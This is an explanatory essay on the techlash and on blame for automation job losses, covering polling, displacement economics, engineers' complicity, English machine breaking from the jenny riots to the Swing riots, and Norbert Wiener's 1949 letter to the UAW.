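# Public Backlash Against Technology Companies and the Blame Placed on Tech Workers for Lost Jobs

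## Lost jobs, blame and responsibility: the basic ideas

Technology companies make and sell computers, software and online services. In the United States they were among the most admired businesses of the early 2010s, but many Americans now distrust them. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans thought tech companies had a positive effect on the country, a figure the economist Paul Krugman cited in an essay summarised by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Everyone agrees that you hate AI, but only Mark Cuban sees why*. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that in June 2026 only 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, the lowest share since the polling firm first asked in 2020. The turn in public opinion in the late 2010s became known as the techlash. One complaint is that the industry's products take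 people's jobs.

That complaint is much older than the industry. English textile workers smashed knitting machines in 1811, and John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930. It is harder to trace whom people hold responsible. A person who loses a job to a machine may blame whoever designed it, sold it or put it to work, or an immigrant who had nothing to do with it. Sometimes people blame tech workers, meaning the engineers, researchers and designers who build the products, as distinct from the executives and owners. Most of the polling on this is American, and American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In a survey of 24,000 adults across 30 countries, cited in an essay by the investor Paul Kedrosky, people in nearly every other country viewed AI more favourably than Americans did.

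### From tasks to jobs

A job is made up of many tasks. A call-centre agent explains bills, calms angry customers, records faults and trains new colleagues, and software may be good at explaining bills years before it can help calm angry customers. Economists call the loss of tasks or jobs to a machine or program displacement, and estimates of it depend heavily on whether they count tasks or jobs. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts that the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks inside each occupation and found that only 9–14% of jobs in the OECD's mostly rich member countries were at high risk from automation. A later estimate, for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, put 80% of US workers in jobs where at least a tenth of the tasks overlapped with what a language model could do. Both figures predate the AI systems of 2026. They are compatible because software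 can do some of the tasks in most jobs while putting few whole jobs at risk.

A firm may not automate a task even when it can. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which a firm gives a task to AI when the full cost of an acceptable result is lower than the cost of a person doing it. The full cost includes computing and the hours staff spend reviewing and correcting the output, so automating a task seldom frees all the time it used to take.

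Overall employment depends on two opposing forces, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, named the displacement effect and the reinstatement effect. Displacement lowers the demand for labour as machines take over tasks, and reinstatement raises it as new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Work can also grow in industries unrelated to the machines. According to *Automation and Taxation* (2021), automation lowers prices or raises incomes, people spend the difference, and other industries expand and hire.

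Reinstatement has historically been substantial. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about six in ten Americans working in 2018 had a job title that did not exist in 1940. But most of the people who held those jobs were not the ones whose work had disappeared, and displacement and reinstatement need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before their paper partly to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and partly to weaker reinstatement.

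Job losses also tend to come before job gains. Esposito and Zhang find that in the early 1980s, existing firms in the US industries most exposed to automation fell behind on employment. New firms seem to have made up some of the difference later, though that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. In their simulations, the size of the loss depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. A sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%, while the same gain spread over seven years produces a dip of about a quarter of a percent, which closes after about seven years. They also cite the historian Carl Benedikt Frey's warning that adjustment can take a generation, which is longer than many displaced workers have left to work. How much job loss AI had already caused was still disputed in late 2026.

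### A call centre with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A company runs a call centre with 100 agents who each take 50 calls a day, 5,000 in all. It buys software that handles 40% of the calls from start to finish. That leaves 3,000 calls a day, or work for 60 agents, if checking the software takes no time.

Suppose first that the number of calls stays the same and the employer cuts staff to match, so forty jobs are lost. The employer may dismiss forty people, or it may stop hiring and wait for forty to leave. In the second case, the people who lose out are would-be applicants, who never see the jobs advertised.

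With the same calls, the employer could instead keep all 100 agents and have them spend longer on difficult calls and call back customers whose problems recurred. The software would then have displaced tasks but no jobs. But the company would be paying for the software on top of the old wage bill, so it would need some reason to think that better service will pay for itself.

The third possibility is growth. Because calls cost less, the company can open its lines at night, and call volume rises by half, to 7,500. The software handles 3,000 of them, leaving 4,500 for the agents, which is enough work for 90 people. Ten jobs are still lost, though most businesses would welcome that much growth. Calls would have to rise by two-thirds to keep all 100 agents busy.

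The same company shows how automation can spread its gains over many people while the losses fall on a few. If an agent earns $40,000 a year and the software costs $600,000, cutting forty agents saves $1.6 million in wages, or $1 million after paying for the software. If the company passes all of that on to its 500,000 customers, each saves $2 a year, which few will notice. Each of the forty agents loses $40,000 a year until they find other work. Until then, the money has only moved from the agents to the customers and the software's seller. The country gains what the agents produce in their new jobs, once they find them. *Automation and Taxation* lists two obstacles: the new jobs may require different skills, and frictions in the labour market slow the move. If the company keeps the $1 million instead, its shareholders gain and its customers save nothing.

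### Who controls what

One of the forty dismissed agents might reasonably ask who did this. The person furthest removed from the dismissals is an engineer at the vendor, the company that makes the software. She wrote the part that works out what a caller wants. She can argue for a design in which the software drafts an answer and an agent gives it, and she can turn down the assignment or resign. She does not set the price or pick the customers, and she will probably never meet an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that designers of automated systems rarely see how their choices affect individuals, and the effects may come years later.

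A tech worker's employer, the vendor, chooses what to build and how to sell it. The economist Daron Acemoglu puts a lot of weight on this choice. He told Goldman Sachs, in an interview that Lichtenberg reports, that the AI industry could build tools that complement workers and is choosing not to. A vendor that advertises its product as a way to cut forty salaries makes job losses more likely, though it doesn't dismiss anyone itself.

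The call centre's owner chooses whether to cut staff or keep them, and controls the notice, the severance pay and any retraining. It has less control over demand, or over whether a rival automates and undercuts it. Investors fund the vendor before it makes a profit, and as shareholders in the employer they can press for lower costs. According to Lichtenberg, Krugman thinks AI executives predicted mass job losses partly to dazzle investors and to frighten businesses into adopting AI quickly.

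Governments set the rules on dismissal and decide how much income people keep when they lose their jobs. According to Kedrosky, people looking for work receive about 67% of their previous wages in Norway, 66% in France and 60% in Germany. In the United States, he argues, losing a job takes away both income and health cover, often for a whole family. A vendor could therefore sell the same software in Norway and the United States and do far more harm in the United States.

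Philosophers call this spread of causes the problem of "many hands". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote that where many people contribute to a mishap, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", a passage quoted in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a study of machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s because of software errors, poor testing and neglected accident reports. Investigators could not attribute the deaths to one person, though several people could have acted differently. The call centre is an easier case in one respect, because nothing malfunctioned and everybody knows who signed the dismissal letters, but it is harder to say what responsibility falls on people further back in the chain of causes.

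### Complicity

The usual word for their position is complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a harm by knowingly contributing to it, without being the one who decides on it. Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin examine the idea carefully in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their later summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes complicity from joint wrongdoing, in which each participant bears full responsibility. In the example, the employer is a principal, while the engineer can at most be complicit.

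Three tests help to decide whether a tech worker is morally responsible for lost jobs. She must have contributed to the losses, known that they were likely, and had a real chance to act otherwise. These tests follow the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in most accounts of moral responsibility.

Lepora and Goodin grade contribution by how close it is to the harm, how easily someone can reverse it and how often it happens. An engineer who improved speech recognition for thousands of different customers is far from the harm to the forty agents, while one who tuned the software on this call centre's own recordings, to meet a target of forty fewer staff, is close to it. Either may answer that a colleague would have done the same work the next day. This is the replaceability argument, which engineers were debating long before call centres existed.

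Blame also depends on what the engineer knew. An engineer who builds software that answers calls may have no idea which customers will use it to cut staff and which will use it to open their lines at night, because buyers put products to uses that designers did not foresee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute among philosophers over whether a person is blameworthy only if she is aware that her conduct is wrong, or whether it is enough that she was capable of realising it. Many more engineers meet the weaker requirement, since anybody who builds call-handling software can work out that some buyers want it to cut staff.

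A senior engineer with three job offers has a real chance to act otherwise, while a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job has much less of one. Lepora and Goodin treat such pressure a little differently. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Joseph Reagle's notes on their book, explains that they consider a person who knowingly contributes under coercion complicit but not to blame. The two approaches agree on whom to blame.

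Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a contribution to somebody else's *wrong*, so it applies to lost jobs only if cutting them was wrong. If an employer that gives fair notice and decent severance does nothing wrong by cutting forty jobs, then strictly the engineer is not complicit, however much she knew. People who call tech workers complicit usually think the layoffs were wrong, or use the word more loosely for any part in a harm. Many arguments about engineers are disagreements about whether the layoffs themselves were wrong.

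### What the polls measure

Pollsters rarely get this far into who did what. They ask about neighbouring things, and the answers do not always move together.

The most commonly cited figure is Gallup's measure of confidence in large technology companies. Interviewers read out a list of institutions and ask people whether they have a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in each, and Gallup adds up the top two answers. *June Wave 1* (Gallup, 2026) gives the total as 32% in 2020, 27% in 2024, 24% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. The 2026 poll of 1,001 adults had a margin of error of four points, so the drop since 2025 could be noise, but the drop since 2020 is too large for that. In 2026, another 38% had "some" confidence and 41% had very little or none. Confidence in big business in general was slightly lower, at 17%.

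Gallup also asks people to rate whole industries on a scale from very positive to very negative, with a neutral option. In August 2025, 59% viewed the "computer industry" positively, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. Two months earlier, only 24% had expressed confidence in large technology companies. That 35-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but the different wording and answer scales may explain part of it. Perhaps "computer industry" makes people think of a working laptop, while "large technology companies" makes them think of Amazon or Meta. The industry's rating had risen from 52% in August 2024, while confidence in the companies fell three points. These opposite movements may mean little, because only about 500 people rated each industry in 2024, with a margin of error of six points. Gallup's 20% and Pew's 71% aren't directly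 comparable either, because Pew asked about the companies' effect on the country.

Polls also measure views of company leaders separately. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a question dated 13 November, covered AI company leaders as a group, and other polls cover individual executives by name. An executive's rating can fall over a lawsuit or a political donation while people happily keep using the company's product.

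Americans' opinion of AI had been improving but has since worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that in the 2026 round of a survey with Bentley University, more people than in past years thought that AI does more harm than good and expected it to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. Fewer people fear for their own jobs, and many who expect national losses think theirs is safe. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before.

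Ratings also need to be compared with those of other industries. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. The pollsters don't mention engineers or ask who is to blame for a lost job in any of these questions. Someone who tells Gallup that they have very little confidence in large technology companies may be thinking of a dismissed call-centre agent, or of something unrelated to jobs, such as their daughter's phone.

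## Machine breaking in England, 1768–1832

No surveys recorded whom English machine breakers blamed, so historians infer it from what they attacked, whom they threatened and what they demanded. Attacks on inventors suggest that workers blamed the people who designed the machines, as some people now blame tech workers, while attacks on employers' property, including old machines, suggest a dispute over pay or conditions. Most of the evidence from 1768 to 1832 suggests that workers blamed employers, and they came close to blaming an inventor or machine-maker in only a few episodes.

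### Spinning jennies

In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented the spinning jenny, a small hand-powered machine that let one person spin several threads at once. Until then, women and children had spun cotton at home on spinning wheels, one thread at a time. In 1768 people in the Blackburn area drove out Hargreaves and his machine, according to the local historian Schofield's *Social Unrest* (1998).

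Hargreaves lived within reach of the people whose work he threatened, but he was not their only target. Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burning jennies and pulling down the houses of weavers who had bought or built them. The attacks soon stopped because the cotton industry was growing fast enough to employ the people the jennies displaced.

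In the late 1770s manufacturers brought in much larger jennies and the attacks resumed. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, an essay that shaped most later work on the subject, points out that the Lancashire crowds of 1778–80 spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were useful only in factories. They also destroyed Richard Arkwright's mill at Birkacre, after a first attempt in which two of the attackers were shot dead and a third drowned. Arkwright had invented a spinning machine of his own, so the crowd could have attacked him as an inventor, but their sparing of the smaller jennies makes it more likely that they attacked him as a factory owner.

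### The Luddites

The Luddite movement began in 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on a hand-operated knitting machine called a stocking frame. The frame was about two hundred years old, so the knitters cannot have been protesting its introduction. Merchants called hosiers owned most of the frames, rented them to knitters in the villages and paid for the stockings by the piece. Trade was slack that year and food was expensive. According to Griffin, the knitters wanted fair piece rates, payment in cash instead of goods, and work only for people who had served an apprenticeship. They also wanted an end to "cut-ups", low-quality stockings that hosiers had them make on wider frames.

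They had few legal ways to press these demands. Parliament had banned trade unions and collective bargaining in 1799, according to Macmillan's textbook account, *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. Textile workers had also petitioned Parliament for protection but got no useful help, even though one petition supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures.

The knitters disabled frames before they began breaking them. In February and early March 1811 they went into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, took the jack-wires out of the frames and left the wires in local churches, to be returned when the employers agreed to terms. The employers did not agree, and on the night of 11 March knitters broke about 60 frames in the village. Two weeks later a public meeting resolved to restore the old piece rates, and the attacks died down for a time.

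Frame-breaking started again in the autumn, when trade worsened and hosiers used more wide frames, which allowed them to replace men with lower-paid women. In November a group broke into the house of a hosier called Hollingworth at Bulwell, even after one of them had been shot dead outside. They smashed his wide frames and furniture but left his standard frames alone. Later groups also broke some standard frames whose owners had cut wages or employed women, so a frame's design was not the only reason for breaking it.

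The attackers claimed to follow a General Ludd. The name came from Ned Lud, who destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. "Luddite" has since become an insult for anyone who resists new technology, and people have used it again in the recent fights over AI data centres.

Hobsbawm thought the insult rested on a mistake. He called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot" and argued that it was often the best tactic available to scattered workers without a union. Knitters worked in small groups across dozens of villages, had no strike fund and could not easily stop others from taking their work. Breaking a frame ensured that nobody else could use it. He quoted the town clerk of Nottingham, who said in 1814 that knitters could strike against a firm whose workers owned their own frames. Firms that rented frames out had more control over their workers, and destroying the frames was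 the surest way to put pressure on those firms.

Older disputes fit this account well. In 1778 knitters wrecked about 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence to Parliament against their demands. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked mills that used new finishing machines. They also attacked property that had not replaced any workers, burning the barns, hayricks and kennels of unpopular clothiers and cutting down their trees.

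The argument fits Yorkshire less well. There the Luddites were croppers, skilled men who sheared the raised surface of woollen cloth, and the shearing frames they broke did the same job. Within a fortnight of the attacks reaching Leeds, most of the frames in all but the largest mills had been destroyed by croppers or disabled by their owners. In April 1812 about 300 people wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury. An attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds failed, and two Luddites died in the gunfight. Croppers then tried to murder Cartwright and murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

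Hobsbawm accepts that some workers opposed labour-saving machines as such, but he thinks they were selective. Printers put up little resistance to power presses, which did not threaten their position. The croppers were clearly losing work to machines, but the men they tried to kill were mill owners, and Griffin mentions no attack on anyone who had designed a shearing frame.

### Troops and the death penalty

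The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight in Portugal and Spain in 1808. Officials and leading hosiers in Nottingham raised £2,000 for rewards. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

Frame breaking was already punishable by 14 years' transportation to a penal colony when the government proposed to make it a capital offence. In the Commons debate of 17 February 1812 (Hansard, *Frame Work Bill*), opponents objected that the courts had not convicted anyone under the existing law because witnesses were hard to find, and that witnesses would be even less willing to speak if the accused might hang. Supporters replied that only the fear of death could break up such a close-knit group. Sir Samuel Romilly, who campaigned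 against capital punishment, complained that the House was legislating without knowing whether the workers acted out of malice against masters who had treated them badly or wanted to destroy machinery that reduced the need for labour.

Lord Byron opposed the bill ten days later in his first speech to the House of Lords, which History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech* reprints. Within days a newspaper published his *Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill*, which protested "That life should be valued at less than a stocking". The bill still became law in March. *The Frame Breaking Act* imposed the death penalty for destroying frames in the hosiery and lace trades, and required anyone who kept someone else's frame to tell the owner of any damage within 24 hours. Ministers suspected, probably with reason, that many knitters had helped to break the frames they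 rented.

The law was temporary, and Parliament repealed it in December 1813. Transportation for life was to replace the death penalty, according to Hansard's *Frame Breakers' Bill*. In 1817 Parliament's *Punishment of persons destroying stocking or lace frames* brought back the death penalty. By then organised attacks in the textile trades had mostly ended, though Lancashire crowds broke about 1,000 power looms in three days in 1826. Griffin attributes the decline to harsh repression and to the strength of the big factories, which the attacks had failed to weaken.

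### The Swing riots

The largest wave of machine breaking came from farm labourers, who earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks with a flail. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Men lost this work, and women and children often took over what remained of it, feeding the machines for lower pay.

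Labourers in East Anglia broke threshing machines in 1816 and 1822. They had some allies among small farmers, who could not afford the machines and had to compete with neighbours who could. One farmer, named Goose, bribed labourers to break a machine at Ditchingham in Norfolk.

On 24 August 1830, about two dozen men destroyed a threshing machine at Wingmore in Kent. They had first asked local farmers to stop using the machines, and they attacked only those who refused. The court gave the men it tried four days in jail, which labourers elsewhere took as a sign that the law was partly on their side. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties over two years, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing", after a fictitious Captain Swing.

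The rioters also demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes, the share of farm output that went to the church. Some groups charged farmers for breaking their machines. In east Hampshire, where threshing machines were rare, people pulled down two workhouses instead. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers had put their machines outside for the crowds to destroy. The home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates who advised farmers to give up threshing machines.

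Rioters also attacked machine makers. In Hampshire they destroyed a works at Fordingbridge and another, Tasker's, at Upper Clatford. Like the software vendor in the call-centre example, these firms made the machines but dismissed nobody. The attacks are the clearest sign in this period of anger at the people who built the machines, but they were rare compared with the hundreds of attacks on farms. For the riots as a whole, the courts hanged 19 people and transported 505.

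### Did threshing machines cause the riots?

Griffin points out that many of the machines had been in use for decades before anyone attacked them. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues go further and think that accounts of Swing and the Luddites greatly exaggerate workers' fear of machines. The historian John Stevenson stressed that rioters often turned on Irish migrant labourers. *Rage against the Machines* (2020), by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, is the fullest test so far of how much the machines mattered.

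Nobody counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from January 1800 to July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, placed by people selling or letting farms or by manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

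The article also gives winter unemployment as 5.5% in parishes without machines and 7.6% in parishes with them. These figures are the gap between winter and summer unemployment, as shown in the working paper behind the article, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017, revised 2019). They cannot be levels, because the article's own summary table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%. Unemployment rose by about 5.5 percentage points in winter, and by a further 2.1 points where machines had spread. Summer unemployment was no different between parishes with and without machines, as expected if the machines took only winter work. The data come from 1834, after rioters had destroyed many of the machines, and cover fewer than 600 parishes.

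Parishes with machines may have differed in other ways that made riots more likely, so Caprettini and Voth first ran a simple regression that controlled for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and similar factors. Parishes had 0.35 to 0.39 more riots for each recorded machine. That estimate could be wrong. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide some of the effect. Some unmeasured factor may have led to both machines and riots. The newspapers also missed most machines, which makes the comparison less reliable.

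To get round these problems, they used soil type as an instrument, meaning something that changes how many machines a parish has but does not otherwise affect riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's wet, heavy clay, so farmers tended to sow it on lighter land. Parishes with more heavy soil therefore had less use for the machines. Farmers' fear of riots also could not have affected the type of soil.

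Going from a parish with no heavy soil to one with only heavy soil lowers the number of recorded machines by about 0.033 and the number of riots by about 0.214. If soil affects riots only through machines, each machine accounts for about 6.5 riots (0.214 divided by 0.033). Caprettini and Voth's exact estimates are 6.4 riots per machine and, after allowing for differences between regions, 6.6. Both are uncertain, and the second could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 and 10.

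This result assumes that heavy soil affected riots only through machines. Caprettini and Voth show that heavy soil had no clear link with poor relief, population density, the mix of occupations or the amount of grain grown, and no link with unrest before 1830. That is good evidence for the assumption, but the poor harvest of 1830 could still have hit wheat parishes harder, with or without machines. According to a test in the working paper, about three-quarters of soil's effect on riots would have to come through some other route before the result stopped being statistically significant.

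The soil method raises the estimate more than sixteenfold, to 6.6 riots per machine. That can't be the average for the whole sample, because its roughly 600 recorded machines would then account for nearly 4,000 riots, and it has only about 3,000. Voth and Caprettini suggest that the soil method picks out parishes where machines did the most harm, namely big wheat growers with many labourers and little other winter work. Random errors in the count and farmers' fear of riots would also have lowered the simple estimate.

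Undercounting probably also inflates the estimate a great deal. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes, or 11%, had ever advertised one. If newspapers advertised about one machine in nine everywhere, the 0.033 recorded machines in the calculation represent about 0.3 actual machines, and the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is crude, and Caprettini and Voth do not make it, but it suggests reading 6.6 as riots per *advertised* machine. The finding that machines caused riots is much firmer than any estimate of how many riots each machine caused.

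In an earlier summary, *Rage against the machines* (2018), Caprettini and Voth also found that machines led to riots, using different instrumental variables (the suitability of land for wheat and the availability of water power).

The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other sources of income. Caprettini and Voth found it only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to 15 manufacturing centres, presumably because a labourer who lost his threshing work could move to a town. Labourers had also earned income by keeping cows and sheep on common land, and the link was markedly stronger in parishes where they had lost that income because landowners had enclosed the commons, taking them out of shared use. Both results come from simple regressions, because the soil method does not work well on half the sample, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

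None of this explains why the riots broke out in 1830 and not ten years earlier. Voth, interviewed for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), compared the riots to a wildfire. Somebody will always throw a match, he argued, so the question is why the forest was dry. Machines and enclosure had helped create the conditions for unrest, and the bad harvest and news of revolution in France added to them. This is compatible with Griffin's view that labourers were bargaining over wages and relief, since losing winter income to a machine gave them good reason to bargain.

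The riots may also have slowed the spread of machines. The working paper reports that, among parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, those at an average distance from a riot later adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than those where one had happened. In a separate comparison over a wider area, a parish at the average distance of 32 kilometres was home to a third more inventors with patents. The abstract says the slowdown lasted "for decades". The published article of 2020 leaves out both findings. They were weaker than the main result because they compare parishes by distance without the soil method, and the patent data stop in 1843.

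Griffin finds that threshing machines did not return to general use in many districts until the early 1840s. Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers had been the most effective machine breakers of all, but he added that nobody can tell how much of the delay they caused and how much came from farmers who had never much wanted the machines.

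## Automation and the engineer's responsibility, 1927–1966

In 1830, farm labourers could walk to the barn where the threshing machine stood. A century later, new machines came out of company and university laboratories, and a worker who lost a job to one rarely knew who had invented it. From the late 1920s, some people began to hold scientists and engineers responsible as a group, and both professions had to respond.

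### A ten-year holiday for science

In September 1927, while much of the British scientific establishment was in Leeds for its annual meeting, the Bishop of Ripon preached a sermon there. According to TIME's *At Leeds*, he suggested that people outside science might be no less happy if every physics and chemistry laboratory closed for ten years and the researchers worked on how people could live together.

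The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) presents the bishop's argument as a moral one, that human nature was not yet fit to use the powers that science kept adding. His argument was not about jobs, and he exempted research in physiology. The press mostly laughed. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who worried about trains going 40 miles an hour.

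### Scientists answer the charge

During the Depression, people began to blame science for unemployment too. In *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*, the historian Daniel Kevles describes the argument of William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor. Green said that workers displaced by machines in the 1920s had found jobs in new industries, but now there were no new industries to take them. The economic writer Stuart Chase said that talking pictures had put 10,000 cinema musicians out of work. Religious writers revived the bishop's idea of a moratorium on research, and it won more attention than it had in the 1920s.

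People still blamed the employer when they could identify one. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was replacing operators with dial exchanges, reportedly eliminating thousands of jobs. Critics complained that it had kept paying its regular $9 dividend without lowering its charges. In 1935 Congress ordered an investigation of the company, including its research policies.

In *Physics in the Great Depression*, the historian Charles Weiner found it hard to tell how many people wanted to halt research, because few said so publicly. Leading scientists still took the threat seriously, since they were asking for public money while Congress was cutting research budgets. Frank Jewett, the head of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, complained of a "senseless fear of science". Scientists were also losing their jobs. By 1933, according to Kevles, General Electric had fired about half of its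 laboratory staff and AT&T almost 40%, so an engineer who had worked on the dial telephone may have been looking for work at the same time as the operators it replaced.

Defenders of science argued that machines had not caused the slump and had made life better. In 1930 the physicist Robert Millikan blamed unemployment on overproduction left over from the First World War, according to TIME's *Jobs & Energy*. Dugald Jackson, head of electrical engineering at MIT, pointed out in a 1933 essay, reprinted as *The End of Drudgery* (2015), that the factory week had fallen from as much as 90 hours to between 40 and 48.

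In February 1934 the American Institute of Physics and the New York Electrical Society held a day-long symposium called "Science Makes Jobs", and President Roosevelt sent a supportive message. Millikan called technological unemployment a myth, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, proposed federal subsidies for invention. In *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, the historian Amy Sue Bix describes a broad public relations campaign in which company leaders and prominent scientists promised that mechanisation would eventually bring prosperity.

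Pessimists Archive's *Einstein Blamed Automation for the Great Depression* recounts a 1933 speech in which Albert Einstein held machines mainly responsible for the slump in Germany and the United States. Howard Scott, the leader of the Technocracy movement, wanted technicians to run the economy, with goods priced by the energy needed to make them. He promised a 16-hour working week and ten times the 1929 standard of living. Bankers and editors invited him to dinner for a few months in 1932, until reporters failed to verify his life story and critics discredited his figures.

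Compton made a more careful case in December 1938, when about 20% of Americans were out of work, in an essay on what he called the "Bogey of Technological Unemployment", according to *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs* (2024). He still thought technological unemployment was a myth for industry as a whole, because inventions created new industries and made goods cheap enough for many more people to buy, but he accepted that the effects on individual workers were often painful. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at Compton's own university, later asked what the people who designed the machines should do about those workers.

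### Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther

Wiener had done wartime research on control and communication, and in 1947 a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided-missile project. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He admitted that his refusal was only a formal protest, since the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. But the request let him raise the moral question, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves if they received similar requests.

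On 13 August 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (the letter is posted online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making servomechanisms, devices that control a machine by measuring what it does and correcting it.

Wiener told Reuther he would have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer and feed it readings from thermometers, photoelectric cells and other instruments. The computer would turn the shafts that drive the machinery, and sensors would feed the shafts' positions back to it. Skilled people would program it for each factory, but the machine would be the same everywhere, so manufacturers could mass-produce it. He expected this to lead to "the factory without employees" and gave the car assembly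 line as an example.

Wiener thought that, with industry organised as it was, the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. If a war took workers into the armed forces and employers had to replace them at once, large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

He turned the corporation down because he did not want to be personally responsible for this. He also thought his refusal alone would change nothing, because the method was so obvious that other people would soon suggest it to industrialists.

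So Wiener offered to help the union without payment. It could take part in making the machines and put the profits into an organisation that served workers, or it could suppress the idea completely, and he would support either choice. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to look for a company with an honest labour policy and give it his ideas, though he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of them.

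Wiener's offer to suppress the machines fits badly with the rest of his letter. If the ideas were "very much in the air", as he wrote, a union might have kept the machines out of the car plants it had organised, but it could not have stopped anyone else from building them. Owning the machines made more sense, but a car workers' union would have had to become a computer manufacturer.

Wiener tried several times to interest unions in the problem. According to a history quoted in the online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, he never got the joint planning he wanted.

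### "Somebody else will build it"

Wiener's worry that others would build the machines anyway is the main premise of the replaceability argument, although he did not use it as an excuse. An engineer who does, such as the one who wrote the call-handling software in the earlier example, might reason that if she refuses the work, the vendor will give it to someone else, and similar software will come out at about the same time. If her choice matters only through the difference it makes, she might conclude that she does nothing wrong by writing the software, because refusing would change nothing.

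One problem with this reasoning is that if being replaceable removed responsibility, almost nobody would be responsible for anything a large organisation did. The manager who signs forty dismissal letters could say that another manager would have signed them, and the call centre's owner could say that a rival would otherwise have undercut it.

Another reply is that refusing delays the project. Suppose the project has to wait three months while the vendor replaces the engineer. The forty agents then keep their jobs for three more months and earn another $400,000 in total. The vendor loses $150,000 in sales, and the call centre's owner or customers go without $250,000 in savings. The agents still lose their jobs, but they have had three months to look for others. If a colleague can take over the next morning, they gain nothing. So delay is a good reason to refuse only when the engineer's skills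 are hard to replace.

Even then, one refusal may add little to the time a new technology takes anyway. Workers had some time to prepare mainly because companies were slow to develop and adopt inventions. A study for the US commission on automation, which reported in 1966, looked at 20 major innovations. For those developed after 1945, it took an average of nine years for anyone to see a discovery's commercial potential and another five to bring a product to market. A separate study of 12 innovations found that it then took between one and 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt them.

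Engineers have more bargaining power if they refuse together. A vendor can usually replace one engineer, but losing a whole team halfway through a project may cost it more than agreeing to a design that keeps agents on the phone. This works only before the software is finished, because afterwards the team has nothing left to withhold. Wiener wanted to give his scarce knowledge to the workers' side instead, but he needed a union that wanted it.

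A refusal can also set an example. The *Atlantic Monthly* published Wiener's 1947 letter, so other scientists could read his refusal and follow it. His letter to Reuther was private and did not name the corporation, so it could set an example to very few people. Some people can also follow such an example more easily than others. Wiener had a professor's salary and lost only the fee when he refused a consulting job, whereas engineers who object to AI projects today are often refusing their employer.

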